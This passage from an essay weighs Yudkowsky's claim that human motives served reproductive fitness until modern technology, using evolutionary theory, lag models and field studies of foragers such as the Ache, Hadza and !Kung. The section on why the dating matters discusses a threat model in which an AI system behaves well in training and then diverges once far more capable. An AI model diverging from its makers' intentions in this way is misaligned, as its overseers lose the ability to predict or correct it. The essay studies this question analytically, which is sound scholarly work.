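# Did human motives serve reproductive fitness before modern technology?

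## The historical claim and what it would mean for it to be true

Natural selection makes inherited traits common when the people who carry them leave more descendants than other people do. Over a very long time, it gave human beings strong appetites for sweet and fatty food, sex, the respect of others, and the company of their own children. In most rich countries today, people satisfy these appetites about as fully as anyone ever has, but they have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep the population level. Biologists, anthropologists and historians of population have argued for decades about when satisfying these appetites stopped leading to more children. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence have recently joined the debate because they think the human case shows how a trained mind can go wrong.

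Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that advanced AI built with current methods will kill everyone. He listed his reasons in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, and three of the numbered points draw on human history. In point 16, he writes that humans do not pursue reproductive success as a goal, although natural selection favoured nothing else. In point 21, he writes that human abilities reached the Moon while human motives stopped fitting reproductive success very well. Yudkowsky calls the fit between motives and reproduction "alignment", the word AI researchers use for the fit between what a system pursues and what its makers intended. In point 15, he writes that farming did not immediately break this alignment, though it came some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans. In his account, the alignment broke when advanced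 technology, including contraception, arrived "in one very fast burst" near the end of that period. People also began to reflect on themselves more and to take more of their behaviour from culture, so many of the conditions behind the old fit failed together.

That passage makes three historical claims, which need separate evidence:

1. Before farming, people's motives led them to behave in ways that served their reproduction well.
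2. Farming left this intact.
3. The break came late and fast, with modern technology.

The word "immediately" allows for some gradual weakening of the link between motives and fitness in the millennia after farming began. But Yudkowsky's next sentence begins with "Instead" and moves directly to the burst, so it is fair to read him as dating the break to recent centuries.

### Fitness, proxies and mismatch

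In evolutionary biology, fitness is the genetic contribution an individual makes to later generations. Researchers usually estimate it by counting surviving children, or grandchildren where the records reach that far. Fitness is only indirectly related to health, so a man who dies at forty leaving eight children has higher fitness than a man who dies at ninety leaving one.

Inclusive fitness also counts what a person does for the reproduction of relatives. A woman who feeds her sister's children helps pass on copies of her own genes. The biologist William Hamilton worked out how to count this in 1964, and *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) restates his method. The helper's inclusive fitness includes the extra children a relative has because of the help, weighted by relatedness: one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling, one-eighth for a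 cousin. The relative's own inclusive fitness excludes those children, so that none is counted twice. Selection favours the help when c < br, where c is the number of children the helper forgoes, b the number the relative gains, and r their relatedness. So a woman who gives up one child of her own breaks even if her sister gains two or her cousin gains eight.

Wild and West are defending this measure against Fromhage and Jennions, who would replace it with one that also credits individuals with the help they receive. The disagreement matters little for the human record because most studies have only counts of children. Wild and West's more important point is that selection leads organisms to appear *as if* (their italics) they were designed to maximise their fitness, which describes how organisms behave without specifying what they want.

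Organisms mostly want proxies for fitness. A proxy is something people want for itself, such as sweetness, sex or status, because wanting it tended to raise their ancestors' fitness. Sweetness is the standard example. Ripe fruit is sweet and full of calories, and where food is scarce an animal does well to eat it before it is gone. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a 2026 review, describes this as an if-then rule with no reference to children: if there is sweet food, eat it at once. Sex works the same way. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an older essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky points out that the brain supplies sexual pleasure without checking whether the act could produce a child. Early humans didn't need that check because enough of the sex led to babies anyway.

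A mismatch is a trait that served fitness in the conditions that shaped it but lowers fitness or health in new conditions. Yudkowsky's example in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* is ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything his ancestors could have found. He describes eating chocolate as leading to weight gain, then fewer dates, then fewer children. The last steps look like guesswork. Much of the harm from sugar, such as diabetes and heart disease, comes after people have had their children, so a sweet tooth could badly damage health while barely reducing fitness. Contraception is a clearer example because it lets people have the pleasure of sex without having children.

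Mismatches arise because selection is slow. It changes a population only as some people out-reproduce others, and according to the 2026 review, an adaptation usually takes thousands of generations. Biologists use the term "adaptive lag" for the gap between a population's current traits and the traits that would now be best.

A trait's "ancestral environment" means the past conditions under which selection shaped it, and those conditions differ from trait to trait. A taste for sugar is far older than the human species, while any dispositions people bring to marriage bargains are presumably younger. The landscapes varied too. Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, list deserts, high mountains, the far north and tropical rainforest among the places where humans lived before anyone farmed, though writers on AI often refer to the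 savanna.

### How late is late?

The dates in the table below for the human species, farming and industry come from Longman and Shaw. The date for cities is when the first large ones grew in southern Mesopotamia, and the date for the pill is its approval in the United States in 1960.

| Event | Years ago | Generations of 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest evidence of *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | about 10,000 |
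| Farming begins | 12,000 to 10,000 | 400 to 330 |
| First large cities | about 5,500 | about 180 |
| Industrial Revolution begins in Britain | about 250 | about 8 |
| Contraceptive pill | 66 | about 2 |

Yudkowsky starts counting 50,000 years ago, which puts the beginning of farming four-fifths of the way through the period. If the count starts with the origin of the species, farming falls in the last 4 percent, and "late" describes it nearly as well as it describes the factory. If adaptations usually take thousands of generations, then farming, at 400 generations old, is also too recent for people to have adapted to it, at least in traits that were not under strong selection. Longman and Shaw themselves call the spread of domestication exceptionally fast by evolutionary standards. Adaptive lag therefore gives no reason to expect that human motives served reproductive fitness as well under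 farming as they had before, and evidence is needed to show whether they did.

Two of the changes were also more gradual than the table makes them look. Farming arose independently in about a dozen places, reached southern Europe some 8,000 to 7,500 years ago, and never reached some peoples. Families in parts of Europe began to shrink before 1800, at least 150 years before the pill, so any break would have a different date depending on whether it came with small families or with modern contraceptives.

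Longman and Shaw, like Yudkowsky, trace the main problem to industrialisation, but for different reasons. They argue that polluted air, noise, artificial light, microplastics and chronic stress may impair the body's ability to reproduce. Yudkowsky's account is about healthy people who could have more children but prefer other things, so evidence for one explanation is not evidence for the other.

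### Three standards of tracking

The claim that the motives of foragers (people who live by hunting, gathering and fishing) tracked their fitness could mean at least three things.

It could mean that people wanted fitness itself, and ate, married and fought as means to that end. Call this tracking as aim.

The historical claim could mean that people's choices, whatever the motive, left about as many descendants as the best alternative open to them would have. This sense, "tracking as best choice", compares what a person did with what the same person could have done instead.

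The claim could also mean that people who got more of what they wanted left more descendants. This sense, tracking as correlation, involves comparing different people. It is by far the easiest of the three to measure, since a fieldworker needs only a list of households with their wealth or rank and their children.

Even if higher-status men had more surviving children, men may not have divided their time in the way that would have maximized that number. An invented village shows why. Every man in it has ten hours a day to divide between seeking status and looking after his children. Each point of status brings one birth, because higher-status men marry earlier or have more wives. Each hour of care raises the share of his children who survive by ten percentage points. An hour spent seeking status gains a man 1 point if he was born into a poor family, 1.5 if the family was middling, and 2 if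 it was rich. All the men love status, and they all spend seven hours seeking it and three looking after their children.

| Family | Status (and births) at 7 hours | Surviving children at 7 hours | Surviving children at 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Middling | 10.5 | 3.15 | 3.75 |
| Rich | 14 | 4.2 | 5 |

Every man in this village spends more hours on status than would maximize his surviving children. If he spends s hours on status and gets k points for each hour, he has ks(10 − s)/10 surviving children. Whatever his luck, that number is largest at s = 5, so by spending seven hours he leaves 16 percent fewer children than he could have. An anthropologist who surveyed the village would find a perfect correlation between status and surviving children, with high-ranking men having twice as many as low-ranking ones, and might conclude that the love of status serves fitness.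 But the correlation comes from differences in luck and doesn't show whether seven hours is too many.

Conversely, every choice could be the best one available and the survey would still show no correlation. This would happen if all the men had the same luck and spent five hours on status, because their status would not vary.

If contraceptives reached the village and halved every man's births, the correlation between status and number of children would still be perfect. A population could therefore pass a correlation test both before and after a break, so correlation cannot be the main standard for judging whether a break occurred.

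### What the pessimists do and do not claim

Yudkowsky and his colleagues deny that people in any period, including the Stone Age, aimed at reproductive fitness. Yudkowsky writes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and a person can hardly aim at something he has no concept of. On his account, the appetites came first, in animals that could not plan, and when human ancestors began to reason, they reasoned about how to get more of what they already liked. He borrows the idea that organisms carry out adaptations rather than calculate fitness from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gives the same account in a 2022 post, in which apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and their smarter descendants invent condoms.

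One objection is that many people in history did want children, and often wanted sons and a long line of descendants. Soares grants this in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, also from 2022, but asks whether you would stop loving your children if they could swap their genomes for silicon and go on living. He thinks most parents would not, and concludes that the love was never for the genes. That seems right as far as it goes, but it means that finding a forager or a medieval peasant with no interest in spreading genes would not refute the pessimists' account, since they predicted it.

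The dispute is over the other two standards, and the pessimists use both. In an October 2025 interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares says that to an observer, ancestral humans would have seemed to eat more or less the foods that kept them healthy and to be reproducing well. That is a loose form of best choice. He also says that smarter humans tended to have more children than their less intelligent competitors, which is a correlation. He acknowledges that a careful observer might have noticed people gorging on honeycomb and suspected a sweet tooth.

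The claim doesn't require human motives to have served fitness perfectly, but neither Soares nor Yudkowsky says how close is close enough, which makes it hard to test. The claim would clearly be true if early people lost 2 percent of their possible descendants to vanity and a taste for honey, and false if they lost half. The invented village's loss of 16 percent falls between the two, where it is unclear whether the claim holds.

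The date of the break matters to the argument about AI because, if the fit looked good for nearly all of history and then failed suddenly, an AI system's good behaviour in training is little evidence about what it will do once it is far more capable, and this is the inference Clearer Thinking's guest draws. If motives and reproduction had instead been drifting apart since farming, or had never fitted well, an observer would have had thousands of years of warning, and AI developers might hope for some too. (Other writers on AI reject the lesson whatever the date: *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* treats human intelligence as a success by evolution's own measure.)

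Several kinds of evidence bear on the history. Evolutionary theory predicts how closely and how quickly selection should bring behaviour to the best choice. Anthropologists have weighed the food that foragers bring home and recorded how many children survive in families of different sizes, which is the closest thing to a direct test of best choice. Others have compared the children of high-ranking and low-ranking men, and described customs, such as lifelong celibacy, that seem simply to leave people with fewer descendants. Living foragers are only a substitute for ancient ones, however. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* (2023) calls small-scale societies the best substitute available but cautions that they are not themselves ancestral. Evidence on the move to farming comes from skeletons, dated settlements and ancient DNA. Parish registers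 and similar records show how many children European families had before industry, and how many of those children died because of conditions in the cities. Finally, researchers are observing some peoples as they take up market goods and modern contraception, and a break of the kind Yudkowsky describes ought to be visible among them as it happens.

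## What evolutionary theory predicts

### Why selection builds proxies

One might expect natural selection to give people a single desire, to leave as many descendants as possible, and to let them work out the rest. Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, argued that a person built this way could not even decide what to eat. Suppose she follows the rule "do whatever will leave me more grandchildren" and has to choose between fruit and faeces. She can't live two lives and compare them. If she eats fruit and ends up with nine grandchildren, she still doesn't know whether faeces would have given her twelve. Trial and error may kill her, and its results come two generations too late. She could watch what her neighbours eat and count their grandchildren, but the neighbours also differ in health, luck and marriage, so she can't tell what the diet contributed. Or she could go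 by smell. That works, but only because she already finds one smell pleasant and the other foul, which means she has a proxy and has stopped following the rule. (Dung flies have the opposite taste.)

Other decisions leave no time to calculate. Someone who sees a tiger running at her would be dead before she had estimated how many grandchildren each possible response would give her. What counts as a mistake also differs between parts of life. It is a mistake to have sex with relatives, to fail to help them, or to sit beside them when one has a contagious illness, but these three errors share no sign that a person could observe.

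Selection avoids these problems because it works on averages. *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1995) describes it as a statistical process that adds up how a design performs over trillions of situations in millions of lives. A habit of responding to a cue spreads if it gains more fitness than it loses over all the occasions when people meet that cue. As an invented example, suppose one rustle in the grass in a hundred is a tiger, running away reduces fitness by one unit, and staying put when there is a tiger reduces it by a thousand. Over a hundred rustles, always running loses 100 units and never running loses 1,000. Selection therefore favours people who run, although they are wrong 99 times in a hundred. Because a good habit can produce many bad individual choices, a test of whether people choose best has to look at habits over many occasions.

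The same reasoning predicts that people will handle common situations with large consequences well and rare, trivial ones badly, and that they will go wrong when a cue stops meaning what it used to mean. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, give an example of such a cue that involves no modern technology. People tend to feel no sexual interest in those they grew up with from infancy. For most of human history those were mainly brothers and sisters, so the aversion prevented inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim introduced a new way of minding children, in which adults raised unrelated children together in small groups, and these children later avoided each other as partners too.

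### Executing adaptations or maximising fitness

Tooby, Cosmides and the anthropologist Donald Symons concluded from this that counting people's babies reveals little about what their minds evolved to do. If people carry out adaptations to past conditions, whether their behaviour raises fitness today depends on how closely present conditions resemble past ones. In the 1995 chapter's phrase, "Organisms are adaptation executors, and not fitness pursuers". Tooby and Cosmides compare counting babies to explaining the Grand Canyon by measuring today's wind, which accounts for the last 0.02 millimetres of sediment and may mislead about the other 3,000 metres.

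The relevant past is the trait's ancestral environment, called its environment of evolutionary adaptedness. This is defined as a statistical summary of the conditions that affected the trait while selection was shaping it, with each condition weighted by how often people encountered it and how much it affected their fitness. The summary can include variation, such as an average temperature and the usual spread around it.

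Human behavioural ecologists, such as William Irons and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, expect people to adjust to local conditions so flexibly that their behaviour stays close to whatever would leave the most descendants. Borgerhoff Mulder tested this among the Kipsigis of Kenya, using a model that zoologists had devised for animals. The model predicts that a female will choose a male who already has a mate when her share of his resources would exceed what any unmated male could offer. According to Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, the model was good at predicting when Kipsigis women would marry a man who already had a wife.

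Critics on the behavioural ecologists' side also objected to the method. Austin Hughes called it "very weak methodologically" to explain present behaviour by past advantages, and Paul Turke objected that nobody can observe the past. These objections have some force, because if a researcher can explain every misfit by pointing to unknown ancient conditions, no observation counts against the theory. Tooby and Cosmides reply that adaptations are themselves evidence about the past, as eyes are evidence that there was light. This reasoning works well for eyes, but applying it to the strength of a taste for status risks circularity, since the researcher may infer the past from the trait and then use that past to explain the trait.

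The two sides were partly answering different questions. Tooby and Cosmides wanted to know how the mind is built, and counting children may indeed be a poor way to find out. But the only way to tell whether foragers' choices left about as many descendants as possible is to count them.

Tooby and Cosmides date the break between human motives and reproductive fitness much earlier than Yudkowsky does, although he builds on their work. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I*, they write that culture began to change conditions faster than genes could follow at least as early as the Neolithic, the period when farming began. They allow that food production and disease prevention have gone well since then, but see no reason to expect the same of family size, help to relatives or fighting in groups. Their theory therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim about foragers but counts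 against his claim that motives still served fitness after farming began. The behavioural ecologists' theory supports both claims, but it does not easily explain the modern break, since people flexible enough to adapt to farming might have adapted to industrial life too.

Even the claim about foragers is less well supported than it seems. Tooby and Cosmides say that the psychological mechanisms behind culture must have tracked fitness before farming, or they could not have evolved. But to spread, a mechanism only has to increase fitness more than the alternatives that exist at the time. A strong sweet tooth could have replaced a weak one while still being well short of the best appetite a forager could have had.

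### People reshape their surroundings

Laland and Brown side with the behavioural ecologists. They think Tooby and Cosmides overestimate the risk of lag, because people change their surroundings to suit themselves. They give three reasons why this process, which biologists call niche construction, should keep behaviour close to what serves fitness.

People offset many changes in their environment before natural selection can adapt their bodies to them. If the climate turns cold, they put on clothes and light fires, so the temperature at the skin hardly changes and there is little selection for bodies that tolerate cold. Earthworms have similarly kept bodies suited to water from their aquatic ancestors, because their burrowing makes the soil wet enough for them.

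People can also repair the damage their inventions do. Towns brought measles, smallpox and typhoid, and later generations responded with drains, clean water and vaccines. Laland and Brown concede that there was a lag. In this case it lasted thousands of years, during which these diseases killed a great many children.

Where invention fails, genes change. Some yam farmers in West Africa cleared forest, which left standing water where mosquitoes bred, and malaria spread. A gene variant that protects against malaria in people with one copy (and causes sickle-cell disease in people with two) then became more common among them. It did not become more common among speakers of related languages who farmed differently. Laland and Brown add that, at the median strength of selection measured in 62 species, a trait could shift by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years in humans.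 (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread: about two-thirds of people fall within one of the average.)

The figure of 500 years is probably too optimistic. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, report that biologists find slower change when they measure over many generations than over few, and selection that keeps reversing direction would produce that pattern. The argument about surroundings also has a gap, because reshaping the world to suit what people want restores fitness only if what they want still serves it. A warm house is comfortable and keeps children alive, but ice cream and contraception also give people what they want, without raising fitness. Laland and Brown list the craving for sugar, salt and fat as a real lag but treat it as an exception, even though their own mechanism should produce such lags wherever a proxy for fitness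 stops tracking it.

Laland and Brown's main evidence is that the human population grew rapidly after farming began. They find it puzzling that people should thrive just as they left the conditions they were adapted to. The growth is good evidence that farming did not ruin human reproduction, but poor evidence about whether people made the choices that would have given them the most children. A new source of food can raise the number of children people have and the number they could have had by different amounts. If foragers raised 2.0 children each out of a possible 2.1, and their farming descendants raised 2.5 out of a possible 3.5, the population would now grow by a quarter every generation, even though the share of possible children lost to poor choices had risen from 5 percent to 29 percent.

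### Gaps that need no modern technology

Evolutionary theory also predicts that even foragers would have fallen short of the choices that best served their reproduction, for several reasons. One is that people kept moving into new environments faster than selection could adapt their motives. A band that reached the Arctic still had appetites and fears that selection had shaped in Africa.

If the climate swings at random from one generation to the next, selection adapts each generation to the weather its parents had. Kopp and Matuszewski note that this response is likely to do harm when the weather changes again. A population can follow slow swings much better if it has enough heritable variation.

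Conflicts of interest matter more, because they arise in every family. For example, another year of milk might raise a toddler's chance of survival by 10 percentage points but lower the next baby's by 15, because the baby would come later or the mother would be weaker. The mother is equally related to both, so her inclusive fitness is higher if she weans the toddler now. The toddler shares only half its genes with a full sibling, so by Hamilton's rule the baby's 15 points count for 7.5, and the toddler does better by demanding more milk. Mother and toddler are in conflict whenever the baby's loss is between one and two times the toddler's gain. Husbands and wives can also have conflicting interests. A man may leave more children by taking a second wife, while his first wife's children go short of food.

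As Cosmides and Tooby point out, no outcome of such a conflict can be best for both parties, and many are best for neither. This makes the best choice harder to define. A mother who gives in to her toddler's screaming leaves fewer descendants than she would if the toddler were placid, but giving in may still be her best option with the toddler she has. An observer who worked out the ideal age for weaning would then find that she had missed it, even though her motives had not failed.

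A gene can also spread in ways that hinder other genes in the same person. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a few genes that pass only from mothers to children. A mutation in one of these genes can spread by helping daughters even if it harms sons and so hinders the spread of nearly all their other genes. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that, strictly speaking, an individual has no single fitness to maximise. The problem is probably small for studies that count surviving children, since the same things help or hinder the spread of most of a person's genes.

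### How lag depends on the speed of change

Biologists have a standard model of lag, in which the best value of a trait, such as the strength of an appetite, keeps changing and the population evolves toward it but stays behind. Distances are in standard deviations, so the total variance in the trait, P, is 1. G is the part of that variance that children inherit. The width of selection, w, sets how gradually fitness falls with distance from the best value. A person at distance d has exp(−d²/2w) times the fitness of a person exactly at the best value. With w = 20, being one standard deviation away reduces fitness by 2.5 percent, and being three away reduces it by 20 percent.

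Suppose the population's average is a distance L behind the best value. Selection then moves the average forward by GL/(w + P) in each generation, a rule that *Global change, life-history complexity and the potential for evolutionary rescue* applies to animals whose larvae and adults face different conditions. Meanwhile the best value moves on by k. At first the population falls behind. But the further behind it is, the harder selection pulls, until the average moves at the same speed as the best value. From then on GL/(w + P) = k, which gives a steady lag of

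L = k(w + P)/G.

The lag multiplies the population's average fitness by exp(−L²/(2(w + P))). In the table, w = 20 and G = 0.3.

| Shift in the best value per generation (k) | Steady lag (L) | Fitness lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 69% |

A tenfold rise in the speed of change raises the loss from 1 percent to 69 percent, because the lag grows in proportion to k and the exponent grows with the square of the lag. The population is already lagging at the slower speed, and the same process produces both losses, so the fit does not break at any particular speed.

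The bottom row is close to the limit of what a population can survive. A population that loses 69 percent of its fitness can keep its numbers steady only if it could more than triple each generation when perfectly adapted. Kopp and Matuszewski put the fastest genetic change that populations can usually sustain at around 0.1 standard deviations per generation. Faster change does happen, but many individuals die. During one drought, the average beak size of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations, and 85 percent of the birds died.

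The same rule gives the time a population takes to recover from a single jump in the best value. With these numbers, the population closes one-seventieth of the remaining gap each generation, and half the original gap in about 48 generations, or 1,450 years. If farming had caused one jump when it began, some 400 generations ago, and the best value had then stayed constant, less than 1 percent of the gap would remain. If the Industrial Revolution had caused one such jump eight generations ago, 89 percent would remain. So lag alone could produce the history Yudkowsky describes, in which people adapted to farming but not to industry.

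That result depends on the values of w and G, though. With w = 100 and G = 0.1, which describe a trait under weak selection with little heritable variation, two-thirds of the gap from farming would remain today. Farming also brought a series of changes rather than a single jump, as villages, herds, inherited land, states and cities followed. And the model covers only traits that selection can increase or decrease using existing variation. Tooby and Cosmides accept that such adjustments could happen within historical time, but say that a complex new mental mechanism could not evolve that quickly. This distinction probably reconciles the model with the estimate that an adaptation takes thousands of generations. Selection could have made farmers a little more patient since the Neolithic, but it could hardly have given them a new faculty for judging how many heirs a farm can support.

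The model rests on other assumptions that may fail:

- The best value moves in one direction at a constant speed.
- Heritable variation stays constant. In simulations of large populations it rose as much as fourfold once the best value began to move, which would cut the lag to a quarter.
- Fitness falls away from the best value along a particular curve. Garnier, Cotto and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation to a changing environment*, found that if selection instead weakens far from the best value, the population can collapse abruptly once change passes a certain speed.
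- The trait follows a bell curve and evolves separately from other traits. In practice, genes that affect several traits can drag one of them away from its best value while another catches up.
- People do not learn.

Behavioural ecologists reject the last assumption. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that flexible behaviour in effect slows the change that genes have to follow. If people compensated for four-fifths of each shift by learning, a k of 0.1 would act like 0.02, and the loss would drop from 69 percent to 5 percent. But learning helps only if the cues people learn from are reliable, and strong responses to bad cues make things worse. The old dispute therefore depends on how fast the best value of each human motive moved and how much of that movement people compensated for by learning. Both are very hard to measure. As of 2013, only one study had tried to estimate the fastest change that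 a particular wild population could survive, and it was about when Dutch great tits lay their eggs.

### Would wanting grandchildren have worked better?

We can also judge how well ordinary motives served fitness by imagining one person who directly wants grandchildren in a band of ordinary foragers. If she would leave many more descendants than the others, their motives served fitness much less well than hers.

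A commenter on *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, a forum post about training AI systems, thinks an early human who cared only about having grandchildren would probably have reproduced more successfully than others. Early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours', and that number is a very good proxy for fitness. The commenter reports feeling better about having a couple of grandchildren than none, but worse about having a hundred, and says that comfort, curiosity and status nearly always outweigh anything to do with children. One modern person's introspection is weak evidence about foragers, but the logic is sound, because someone who cared only about grandchildren would never trade one for prestige or an easy life.

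Part of Cosmides and Tooby's argument also wouldn't apply to her. They point out that copying others is useless if the others haven't solved the problem either. A whole band of people like her would have nobody to copy, but her neighbours have solved the problem because they have the usual tastes and disgusts, so she can eat what they eat and run when they run.

The first argument against consciously planning for descendants is that it is slow, since the planner would have to work out what her neighbours simply feel. The post's author replied to the commenter that such planning would have had to succeed in practice, and that people who tried it might have overthought things and died. The genome would also have needed some way to strengthen the desire for descendants. Most people have no overriding wish for grandchildren, perhaps because the wish wouldn't have increased fitness, or perhaps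 because selection had no easy way to produce it. If the second explanation is right, the absence of the wish is no sign that ordinary motives were close to the best for fitness.

A bigger problem is that she could learn very little by counting grandchildren. Suppose some habit, such as sharing meat widely, raises a family's surviving grandchildren from 10 to 11 on average, and families typically differ from the average by about 5 for other reasons. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, she would need to observe about 400 families that share widely and 400 that don't, which is more than any forager knows. Selection has in effect compared such families over thousands of generations, so an ordinary forager who simply enjoys being generous gets the benefit without any arithmetic.

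A person who wanted grandchildren would therefore do best if that desire were added to the usual appetites, and worst if it replaced all her other desires. Even as an addition, it would help only where the usual appetites led to losses large enough for one person to notice, such as babies dying because births were too close together, or a life without children. Where the effects were small, she would do better to trust her feelings. The size of her advantage would depend on how often foragers made large, visible mistakes, which we can't determine from theory.

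## Field tests of whether people made the best choice: food and family size

Anthropologists have tried to measure how often foragers made large mistakes. They list the options people had, calculate which one would have brought in the most food or left the most surviving children, and compare it with what people did. Food is much easier to study than family size because a fieldworker can weigh and time a day's hunting in a day, while a family takes decades to complete. But food, and any time saved in getting it, contributes to fitness only if people turn it into surviving descendants.

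### Choosing what to hunt and gather

The usual test is whether foragers follow the prey-choice rule. A forager who comes across an animal or plant should stop for it if it gives more calories per hour of handling (chasing, digging, butchering) than he would average per hour by continuing to search.

Suppose a man with a bow searches for eight hours and finds one deer, worth 12,000 calories, which takes him two hours to chase and butcher. He averages 1,200 calories an hour. He also passes two monkeys, each worth 1,500 calories for an hour's work, and stopping for both would raise his average to 1,250. He passes five small birds too, each worth 300 calories for half an hour's work. Stopping for those as well would lower his average to 1,138, so he should leave them, however many there are. If a shotgun doubled the number of deer he killed in the same search, deer alone would bring him 2,000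 calories an hour, and he should ignore the monkeys too, because they would lower his average to 1,929.

*Foraging Decisions Among Ache Hunter-Gatherers* (Hill, Kaplan and colleagues, 1987) tested the rule in eastern Paraguay. The northern Ache lived entirely by foraging until the mid-1970s. By the time of the study, most lived at a mission farm and spent about a quarter of their days in the forest, where the researchers weighed their food and timed their work. Over four months the Ache took 16 kinds of food, and all 16 gave more calories per hour of handling than the Ache averaged overall. If half the edible things in the forest beat that average, and people had chosen without regard to calories, the chance of all 16 doing so would have been about 2 in 100,000.

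The Ache also behaved like the man in the example when they changed weapons. Men with bows shot monkeys and small birds, but men with shotguns ignored them, and the researchers calculated that pursuing these animals with shotguns would have lowered the men's returns. This is the more impressive result, because the Ache had not had shotguns long enough for selection to adapt them to the weapon, so they must have adjusted by learning, as behavioural ecologists would expect.

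But passing the test doesn't prove that the Ache got as much food as they could. A hunter who ignored the deer in the example would average only 300 calories an hour from monkeys, and the birds would then be worth taking under the rule. Hill and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also saw Ache foragers skip foods that they should always take under the rule. Women walking to a new campsite passed dozens of palms a day and used only some of them, perhaps because they were travelling rather than looking for food.

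The evidence on food suggests that foragers came fairly close to the best choice, at least in which foods they took and as measured by calories. Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues (1985), in *How Much Is Enough?*, used data from the Ache and other groups to compare optimal foraging with an older idea in anthropology, that foragers need little and stop when they have enough. If that idea were right, foragers would regularly have left food uncollected that might have raised more children. Its predictions generally failed, while those of optimal foraging generally held.

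### Do men hunt to feed their families?

The main challenge to that conclusion concerns men who hunt large animals. Kristen Hawkes, who worked on the Ache studies, argued in the early 1990s that these men hunt to show off. A big kill feeds the whole camp, and the attention it draws brings the hunter sexual partners or deference. She and her colleagues reasoned that if men mainly wanted to feed their families, they would forage much as women do. She cited a report that Ache men would get more calories by extracting palm products all day than by hunting.

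Gurven and Hill (2009), in *Why Do Men Hunt?*, replied that the palm figures were wrong. A laboratory had overestimated how much of the palm fibre people could eat, and the figures left out the time needed to find a suitable tree, although only one palm in 35 has starch worth extracting. New experiments gave about 1,050 calories an hour for groups living on palms alone. In 27 years of records, Ache men got about 830 calories an hour from hunting, but about 1,340 from everything they collected on an ordinary day, including honey and fruit. Hunting alone therefore yielded about a fifth less per hour than palms. Everything the men collected yielded more per hour than palms, although Gurven and Hill call the two comparable given measurement error.

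Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a man hunting big game makes a kill on only about 4 percent of days, but he averages about 1,500 calories an hour. Small game yields 375 to 1,170, and women digging roots or picking berries get about 900. The benefit to his children depends on how much of the meat's value reaches them. If his family kept a quarter of the meat and never got anything back for the rest, it would gain 375 calories for each hour he hunted, and he would do better to dig roots. To match the 900 calories from roots or berries, the family has to keep or get back three-fifths of the meat's value.

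Hawkes thinks little comes back. Gurven and Hill collected evidence that a good deal does:

- A Hadza hunter's family gets about 30 kg of meat from each of the largest kills, against 13.5 kg for other families.
- Among the Hiwi of Venezuela, families returned 35 to 45 percent of the meat and fish that men gave them *because* the men had given it, after allowing for kinship and for how near they lived.
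- Ache men on forest treks gave no more meat to families that had given them more. But the Ache do not usually invite a man who refuses to hunt on the next trek.

Gurven and Hill also report a case that supports Hawkes. Among the Meriam of the Torres Strait, men regularly go after large fish when they could get more food by collecting shellfish or catching small fish, as the women do. Differences in nutrients between the foods don't explain this choice. The dispute has since narrowed. In *Family Provisioning Is Not the Only Reason Men Hunt*, Hawkes, O'Connell and Coxworth quote Gurven and Hill as accepting that mating and status may often motivate men, and say that this was their own point all along.

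Even if Hawkes is right that men hunt to show off, that would not show that their motives worked against their fitness. A man who brings home less food may lose a fraction of a child on average, but he still has more children overall if his reputation gives him one more with another woman. Whether hunters' status did bring them more children is a separate question. Hawkes's account would mean that calories are the wrong measure of a man's best choice, and that his best choice differs from his wife's. Meriam men bring in less food than they could, but the fishing data don't show whether they also leave fewer descendants than they could.

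### Spacing births

Studies of family size count surviving children directly. They build on the work of the ornithologist David Lack, who proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that gives them the most young they can feed. He tested this by moving chicks between nests. If parents already have the best number, adding or removing chicks should leave them with fewer survivors. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, report that the results across species are mixed. Kestrels given extra chicks raise more young that season but are more likely to die, so they leave fewer young over their lives.

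Researchers can't move human babies around in this way, so anthropologists compare births that came close together with births further apart. They first studied the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari desert in southern Africa. In 1978 Nicholas Blurton Jones and Richard Sibly modelled the load a !Kung woman carries on her back and calculated that she should have a baby about every four years, which is roughly what !Kung women did. In 1986 Blurton Jones checked this against child deaths. Children born close together died so much more often that, on this evidence, the spacing !Kung women followed left close to the largest possible number of survivors.

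Pennington and Harpending (1988), in *Fitness and fertility among Kalahari !Kung*, came to the opposite conclusion from records of 491 women in two !Kung populations, which Harpending had collected in 1967 and 1968. They found no relationship between family size and child deaths. !Kung women averaged about five births, but the number of children who reached reproductive age kept rising with the number of births up to the largest families recorded, so the best number of births was at least that large.

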